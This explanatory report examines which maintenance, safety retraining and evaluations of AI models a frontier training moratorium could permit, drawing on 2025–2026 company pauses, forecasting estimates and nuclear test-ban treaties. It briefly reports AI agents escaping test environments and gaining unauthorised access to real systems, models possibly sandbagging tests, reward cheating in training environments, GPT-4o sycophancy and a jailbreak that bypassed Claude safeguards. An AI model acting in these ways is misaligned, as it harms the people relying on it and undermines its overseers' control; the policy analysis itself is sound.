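# Permitted Maintenance, Safety Retraining and Evaluation of AI Models Under a Frontier Training Moratorium

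## What a training moratorium stops and what existing models still need

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a binding halt on training AI models beyond a set limit, either in one country or under an international agreement. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People who propose a moratorium want to prevent, or at least postpone, systems that nobody could control. Most do not propose switching off the models already in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people were using such systems at the start of the year.

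Existing models still need maintenance during a moratorium because attackers find ways around their safeguards, users run into behaviour the developer never intended, and the facts the models learned in training go out of date. Maintenance is work that keeps a model secure, working and within its intended behaviour without making it more capable. However, several kinds of maintenance use the same techniques that developers use to raise a model's capability. The moratorium therefore has to specify which work may continue and how outsiders can check it, since forbidding all these kinds of maintenance would leave known faults in place and permitting them all might not halt much.

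### Making, running and testing a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means changing the weights. The first and usually largest round is pretraining, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text and other data. Early in pretraining, a model may continue "The capital of France is" with anything, but later it continues with "Paris". Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

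Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. The simplest form is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples from one domain or examples of the output they want. A company might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. Reinforcement learning is another form, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and a scoring process rewards the good ones. If the task is to solve an equation with a known solution, a program can check the final number, and the training step then makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of attempt that produced the correct answer.

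Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying 0.3 by 1.7 is one such operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion of them a second, or about 8.5 × 10^19 in a day at that rate.

Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, such as a travel itinerary a user asked for. It also uses FLOP, but it doesn't change the weights.

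An evaluation is a standard test with a score. SimpleQA, for example, consists of about four thousand short factual questions, and the tester counts how many the model gets right. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model, for example by trying to talk it into writing code for a break-in. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. A model that fails a programming task at the first try may pass once testers let it run its code and read the error messages, and testers who skip that step will underestimate the model's ability.

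### Work on a model after its release

Developers often update a released model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) records five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it went into ChatGPT, each with new post-training. Post-training is only part of maintenance, and the table lists the main kinds of work and whether each one changes the weights.

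| Work | Example | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes to serving software | Closing a hole through which one customer could read another's conversations | No |
| New system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) | Telling the model to stop flattering people | No |
| Separate misuse classifier | A smaller AI system that blocks requests for attack code | Not those of the main model, though the classifier has weights of its own |
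| Refusal fine-tuning | Training on examples in which the model declines to help with a weapon | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for behaviour | Rewarding replies that direct a distressed user to real help | Yes |
| Knowledge updates | Adding recent events | No, if the facts come from a prompt or database; yes, if they come from further training |
| Capability tests | A set of programming problems | No, unless testers fine-tune a copy |
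| Red-teaming | Outsiders trying to get past the safeguards | No, unless the attackers fine-tune a copy |

Developers can update a model's knowledge through its system prompt, without training. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, in which the company tells the model that the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction weeks later. These events happened after Claude's training data ends, so the prompt is the model's only source for them.

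Capability tests can require changing a model's weights. A model may deliberately underperform when tested, and one remedy is to fine-tune it on the tested task to see whether hidden ability emerges. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests this for tests of AI research skill. The testers would then be training a model in the skill that worries the moratorium's drafters, though only in a copy that stays in the laboratory. A flat ban on weight changes would prevent the people who check compliance from using this method.

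Developers can also restore an older version of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. Neither step required training. A rollback only works if the older version lacks the fault, and in this case the fault was new.

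### A safety fix that needed new weights

The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August 2025 often responded badly to ChatGPT users who were in the middle of a psychotic or manic episode. OpenAI replaced it with an updated version on 3 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating replies, and that OpenAI then post-trained the model, which changed its weights.

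OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both versions. The share of replies that stayed within the company's policy rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a set of hard conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI ran the tests itself, used AI models as graders, and built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so 0.273 does not describe performance on ordinary traffic. The company estimates that undesired replies fell by 65% in real conversations about difficult mental health topics. It also estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is hundreds of thousands of people at a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users.

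If a moratorium had forbidden every change to a released model on 1 September 2025, OpenAI could still have shown crisis hotlines more widely, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and reminded people to take breaks. It did all of these in addition to updating the model. Going back to GPT-4o would have been a poor substitute for the update, because clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in the mental health conversations. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to leave the August model in service with its fault or withdraw it.

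Only one test in the addendum, SimpleQA, bears on whether the update also made GPT-5 more capable. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the rate of invented answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52, so the model became, if anything, slightly worse at recalling facts. OpenAI included no test of mathematics or programming, the skills a regulator would ask about first.

Some faults can be fixed without retraining the main model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding. Because this fix involved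 training a smaller system, a moratorium on "any training" would have prohibited it. Classifiers are also better suited to misuse than to distress, since they can block a request for attack code, but a person in crisis needs a good reply from some model.

### Proposals for a halt and for a slowdown

The idea of a training moratorium reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory did so. The letter also called on developers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, but it did not define how to distinguish that work from the training it wanted stopped. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported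 that in October 2025 the same institute gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

A month later, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta (2025) published a draft treaty with articles and definitions, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. All four work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction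 from AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such odds from any other technology. The United States and China would lead the coalition, since a country that stops alone would lose its lead to the next.

One of the two main parts of the MIRI draft agreement is control of AI chips. Governments would find the existing chips, move every sizeable cluster into declared facilities and let inspectors check what the chips are used for. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and retraining of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

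The second pillar restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers get more capability out of the same chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restrictions would cover training methods that significantly raise general capability or cut the computation needed for it, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and decentralised training. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would not be restricted.

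The draft would let people keep using today's models. Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever its purpose, so a safety update like GPT-5's would fall under the lower ceiling. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for activities it deems safe, and the draft gives safety evaluations as an example. Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspection and the end of the American lead. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

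More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Willison later gave the number as 1,324. A week before publication, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask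 the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The statement's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Nate Soares of MIRI sees that as the statement's weakness, and thinks phrases like "emerging risks" hide the prospect of AI displacing humanity altogether. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but thinks it had to be to attract so many signatures. The case against any slowdown is partly economic and partly about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, and notes the fear that a one-sided slowdown would let Chinese developers take the lead.

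A halt allows no growth in frontier capability, so every permitted retraining run risks breaking it. A run wrongly labelled as maintenance does less damage under a slowdown, where some growth is legal anyway. The AI Futures Project offers versions of both as forms of "pacing", which it defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear. Under a slowdown, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, with the small remainder free for other work. For a temporary halt, the customer share could rise to 100%, which, read literally, leaves nothing for safety retraining. The group would like to add an allowance for safety work to the halt, but sees a complication in telling that work from capability work. When OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026, it chose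 to continue smaller training runs and evaluations.

### One procedure for refusal and for mathematics

Reinforcement learning complicates a moratorium because the same process can make a model safer or more capable. As OpenAI describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Rewarding the model for declining a request for a nerve agent teaches it to refuse, while rewarding it for the correct answer to an olympiad problem teaches it mathematics. The chips and training software can be the same in both cases. Because the difference is in the prompts and scoring, an inspector who sees only how much computation a company uses could not tell which kind of training it was doing.

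Companies also don't keep the two kinds of training apart. OpenAI says its reward signals for ChatGPT take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. A single update trains the model on all of these at once, and the signals interfere with each other. In its early assessment of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A regulator who allowed only "the safety part" of such an update would be asking for a model that OpenAI had never trained or tested. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities as well.

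An agreement could separate permitted from forbidden retraining in three ways. A limit on computation would allow any retraining below a set number of FLOP. A limit on measured capability would allow retraining as long as the new version does no better on agreed tests than the reference version, the copy of the model recorded when the moratorium begins. A limit on purpose would allow retraining for listed aims, such as refusing misuse, and forbid it for others, such as better mathematics. An agreement can combine these limits. Scher and colleagues base their agreement on a computation limit, with exceptions for particular activities. They write that they would have preferred to limit capability but chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

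## How much capability can still grow while large training runs are stopped

A limit on training computation restrains capability only to the extent that capability comes from large training runs. Developers can also make AI systems more capable by post-training existing models, giving them better prompts and tools, letting them compute for longer on each question, searching for better algorithms in small experiments, and using existing models to do AI research. Maintenance uses most of the same methods, so a clause that permits it must address each method or leave developers free to use it to increase capability.

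### Improving a model that already exists

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) surveyed tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work), picking the best of several answers, and generating better training examples. Researchers had tried these techniques on different tasks, so to compare them the survey converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, if a model scores 60% with a web browser and would need five times the training computation to score 60% without one, the browser's gain is 5.

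Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a retraining ceiling of 1% would have allowed most of them. The survey is limited as a forecast because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which over-represent techniques that worked. Each gain was also measured on particular benchmarks, and two techniques with a gain of 5 don't combine to give 25 if they correct the same errors.

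Reinforcement learning has since produced large jumps on some tasks. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI compared GPT-4o with o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI did not say whether the two models shared their pretraining, so differences in pretraining may explain part of the gap.

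More inference raised o1's score further. It solved 83% of the problems with 64 attempts at each and a vote among the answers, and 93% when a separately trained scorer picked from 1,000 attempts. This gets expensive, but a ban on training doesn't restrict it, and some proposals for a slowdown would make more inference available. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of its plan in which the share of a company's computation that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

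A regulator could not distinguish better prompts and tools from maintenance by looking at the method, because an instruction to test code before answering goes into the same system prompt as an instruction to stop flattering people. Customers can also write the code-testing instruction themselves. To limit capability gains from prompts and tools, an agreement would have to restrict what the finished system can do or what people may use it for.

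Post-training takes place inside the company, so a limit can cover it, but only if the drafters choose a measure that reflects it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss alone would not have covered the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason.

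### Better algorithms from small experiments

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast training methods had improved. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, or a halving every four to five months. They used benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training that text prediction misses, so the two rates measure slightly different things.

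According to the first of these papers, larger training runs had contributed even more than better algorithms up to 2023. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a ceiling on training compute would delay developers. A developer who kept to the MIRI draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need methods 100 times as efficient to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. That would take about two and a half years if efficiency grew sixfold a year, and nearly four and a half years if it grew 2.8-fold. The real delay would probably be longer, because both rates come from a time when companies were adding chips quickly and could try new methods at full scale.

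How much longer capability can grow during a halt depends on what drives research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computation for experiments as the input that produces better algorithms. The paper tracks the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon, which implies that a company whose computation stopped growing would stop making progress. The assumed link between computation and progress is contestable, and it rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research on a fixed stock of chips.

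A clause that exempts training runs based only on their small size will exempt algorithm research along with safety research, since both can begin with a few hours of training on a small model. A method that trains models to refuse requests using less compute may also reduce the compute needed to train them in mathematics.

### Existing models doing AI research

Experts who attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also reports that the experts disagreed about how quickly research would be automated and how important this would be.

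Some outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

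METR credits AI itself with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy them more computation for their experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this extra computation did much of the work. To show how the two inputs combine, Tadepalli borrows an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

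software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI systems. If the computation for experiments stays fixed and AI doubles the labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the speed. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't depend on them. But under any equation of this kind, research can still accelerate during a training ban as long as companies can use their existing models for it.

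### Three pauses by AI companies in 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, each had to decide what could safely continue, though neither intended its pause as a model for a moratorium.

| Announcement | What the company stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work |
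| Anthropic, 31 August | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Research and development, including work on better algorithms |

OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, though it announced no halt to pretraining, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early signs suggested that a model called Astra might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, while many other jobs stayed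 on hold until they met the new security standard. A moratorium could also give priority to safety and alignment work.

Anthropic paused some training in August after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and collects rewards. It built a classifier to catch escape attempts, then restarted most of the training, but kept some environments off until a person could review them.

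Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could collect by cheating, and reinstated those only after repairs. The purpose was safety, but a repaired task also teaches a model more than a broken one, so the month of work may well have made the next training run more productive. A regulator who had approved the freeze as maintenance would have struggled to estimate how much the repairs added to capability.

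Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* observed that neither company was stopping. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about this time. The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that training had likely finished a while before, and that the last few weeks were spent clearing the model for release. A moratorium will face the same situation on its first day, so it needs a rule for models that are trained but unreleased and for models halfway through post-training. Without one, the frontier will keep advancing for months on work already done.

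Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November pause in an essay. The company wanted more time to protect the weights of its next model and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

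Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use the computing power for post-training. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a sham. Both comments are guesses, but the first identifies a real gap, because delaying pretraining does not limit how the company uses the idle chips.

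### Waiting periods

Amodei's essay also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each model that advances the frontier. The wait is meant to slow, while people test the new model, the loop in which each model helps build the next.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to surface in more capable models. It would apply to any family of models with a version substantially more capable than the last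 model to complete the wait.

Two of annawang's provisions matter for maintenance. The first would let the developer keep training the same weights during the wait. Blocking this training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime for use when training resumed. The second would let the auditor release a named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model that a newly patched one could counter. The legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. An urgent safety fix would need a similar procedure under a moratorium.

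Under a complete halt, however, nobody trains a more capable model, so every existing model will have completed its 90-day waiting period within three months and can then be used for AI research. A freeze, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines as a rule that sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research, would last longer. A moratorium that relied on a freeze would also have to specify whether models may help with safety research, where their help could be most welcome.

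### How long the delays might be

The AI Futures Project has estimated what several of these measures would achieve. Most of the figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
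|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
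| 15% cap on computation for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. A run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this effect is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it is repeated for every new AI model.

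Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delay is small because researchers keep using the best AI model that has already cleared its wait, which is only slightly worse. Their result agrees well with Lifland's but adds no independent support because it comes from the same model.

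All these figures depend on assumptions about dates and compliance. The 60- to 90-day estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The cap is also assumed to begin in January 2027. Lifland's results are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean describe theirs as a rough estimate. They add that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

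The results depend most on how research labour and computation are assumed to combine. If computation for experiments were the only input, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, keeping new models away from research would delay nothing, while a cap would work well. If AI labour drives progress, waiting periods become more useful. Tadepalli's equation lies between these two cases. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its computation for capabilities research. According to the equation, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same, and restoring the speed would take a little more than three times the labour. The cap would make that increase harder, since it also covers the computation used to run AI researchers. For reasons like these, elifland and romeo find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly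 better. They would ideally combine the two, because caps slow progress at once and waiting periods have more lasting benefits.

These models can't be checked against real results, because no one has observed an intelligence explosion or can rerun November 2026 without Anthropic's delay. They are more useful for comparing measures under one set of assumptions than for predicting dates. They also describe companies that continue to develop new AI models, so they don't show how much capability permitted retraining would add during a full halt.

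### Slowing down without stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and a leading company can pull others towards better practice, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

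In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his present proposals would not add that much time. The AI Futures Project's figures support their view, since only the cap on computation would add close to a year, and Amodei rates that cap below capability-based rules.

Lifland disputes the premise as well. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

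Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful practice will also be enough for superintelligence. If Anthropic's own standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, then raising other companies to those standards hardly makes up for speeding everyone up.

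The two positions imply different defaults for permitted work. Under Amodei's position, companies may continue research unless a rule makes them wait, so a safety update needs no special permission. Lifland's pause stops all research that the agreement doesn't list, so a safety update is allowed only if it is listed.

China is central to both. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers that the American lead in chips matters more, since the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could slow down and then speed up again. Parrack considers ways this could fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and the United States could not, or if export controls broke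 down. The argument fits a slowdown better than a halt, because a country that bans the research cannot use its extra chips for it until the ban ends.

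## How nuclear and chemical weapons treaties define permitted work

Arms control negotiators have already written rules of this kind. Countries that limited their nuclear tests kept their warheads, which age and need repair, and countries that gave up chemical weapons kept laboratories and industries that use some of the same substances. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits the size of nuclear test explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans any nuclear explosion, and the Chemical Weapons Convention permits work with toxic chemicals depending on its purpose.

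### A cap on the size of tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They also promised to keep the number of tests to a minimum, according to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians. The treaty gives no figure for that minimum, so neither side could show that the other had exceeded it. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that in 1976 each announced it would observe the yield limit.

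The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as moving earth for an engineering project. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, explains that this gap needed closing because a nuclear explosive for engineering uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. The two countries signed a companion treaty with the same cap so that neither could test a larger weapon under the guise of excavation.

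Each side could estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, but the strength of those waves also depends on the rock's density and water content and on the depth of the water table. According to the encyclopedia entry *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments dealt with uncertainty about yields by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

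Weapon design could continue below the cap. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, write that the United States had developed ways to certify weapons with tests of less than one kiloton. Developers can likewise improve algorithms in experiments far below a ceiling on training computation.

### A ban on any nuclear explosion

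The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size. Under Article I, each state promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". By March 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, according to *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a collection of official documents. It is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and only 35 of them have. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

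The words "any other nuclear explosion" rule out peaceful explosions as well. China wanted to allow them, but the other negotiators held that any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits, whatever its stated purpose.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The US State Department's analysis, *Article I*, explains that the United States thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. American officials instead interpret the treaty as "zero yield", meaning that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The Clinton administration committed itself to zero yield in 1995, and *The Status of Negotiations* reports that Russia agreed that October to seek a zero-yield treaty.

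A chain reaction has a sharp physical threshold. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, then 100 splits cause 90 more, then 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 in all. If k is 1.1, the number of splits per round grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 rounds.

Subcritical experiments keep k below 1, so a chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of nuclear material, usually plutonium, and measure how it behaves. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes lowering a six-foot vessel for such experiments into a facility 1,000 feet underground in Nevada. The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, reported after the 34th American experiment in May 2024 that none of the experiments had produced a self-sustaining chain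 reaction. Russia has reportedly held similar experiments since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

Some nuclei split in these experiments and release energy, but the State Department says the treaty bans explosions, not every release of nuclear energy, which would have included power stations. Its *Article I* analysis lists other permitted work, including computer modelling, laser fusion, replacing warhead parts and designing new weapons. That list is in an American document that other countries did not sign. The negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test because preparation was too hard to define and too costly to verify.

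The main disagreement concerns hydronuclear tests, in which the chain reaction briefly grows (k exceeds 1). Their nuclear yield ranges from the equivalent of a few grams to a few kilograms of TNT, usually much less than the yield of the chemical explosive in the same device. The United States considers these tests banned. Its chief negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, said that Russia and the other nuclear powers had accepted this, and Russia's own ambassador said the ban had no thresholds. But Péczeli and Goodwin cite a former American laboratory director who recalled Russian weapons officials saying that anything undetectable is allowed. In 2020 the State Department reported that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield. The treaty text does not settle whether hydronuclear tests are banned, because it never mentions yield or chain reactions.

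The treaty's monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so its distant sensors can't identify a hydronuclear test, which is far smaller. The threshold is clear to the physicists running an experiment, but other governments can't tell whether they have crossed it. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that the best check is to have someone in the room.

Such doubts can last for years. In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. China denied it. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* includes an assessment by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, which found a small seismic event that day. If it was an explosion, its yield would have been 3 to 15 tonnes without decoupling and perhaps several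 hundred tonnes with it, but NORSAR could not rule out an earthquake. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force.

The United States is trying to improve its detection of nuclear blasts. NNSA (2026) announced an underground experiment with chemical explosives on 30 September, and Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the experiment focused on decoupled explosions.

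### Maintaining warheads without exploding them

The United States conducted 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, exploding devices to see whether they worked. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses non-nuclear experiments and computer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work.

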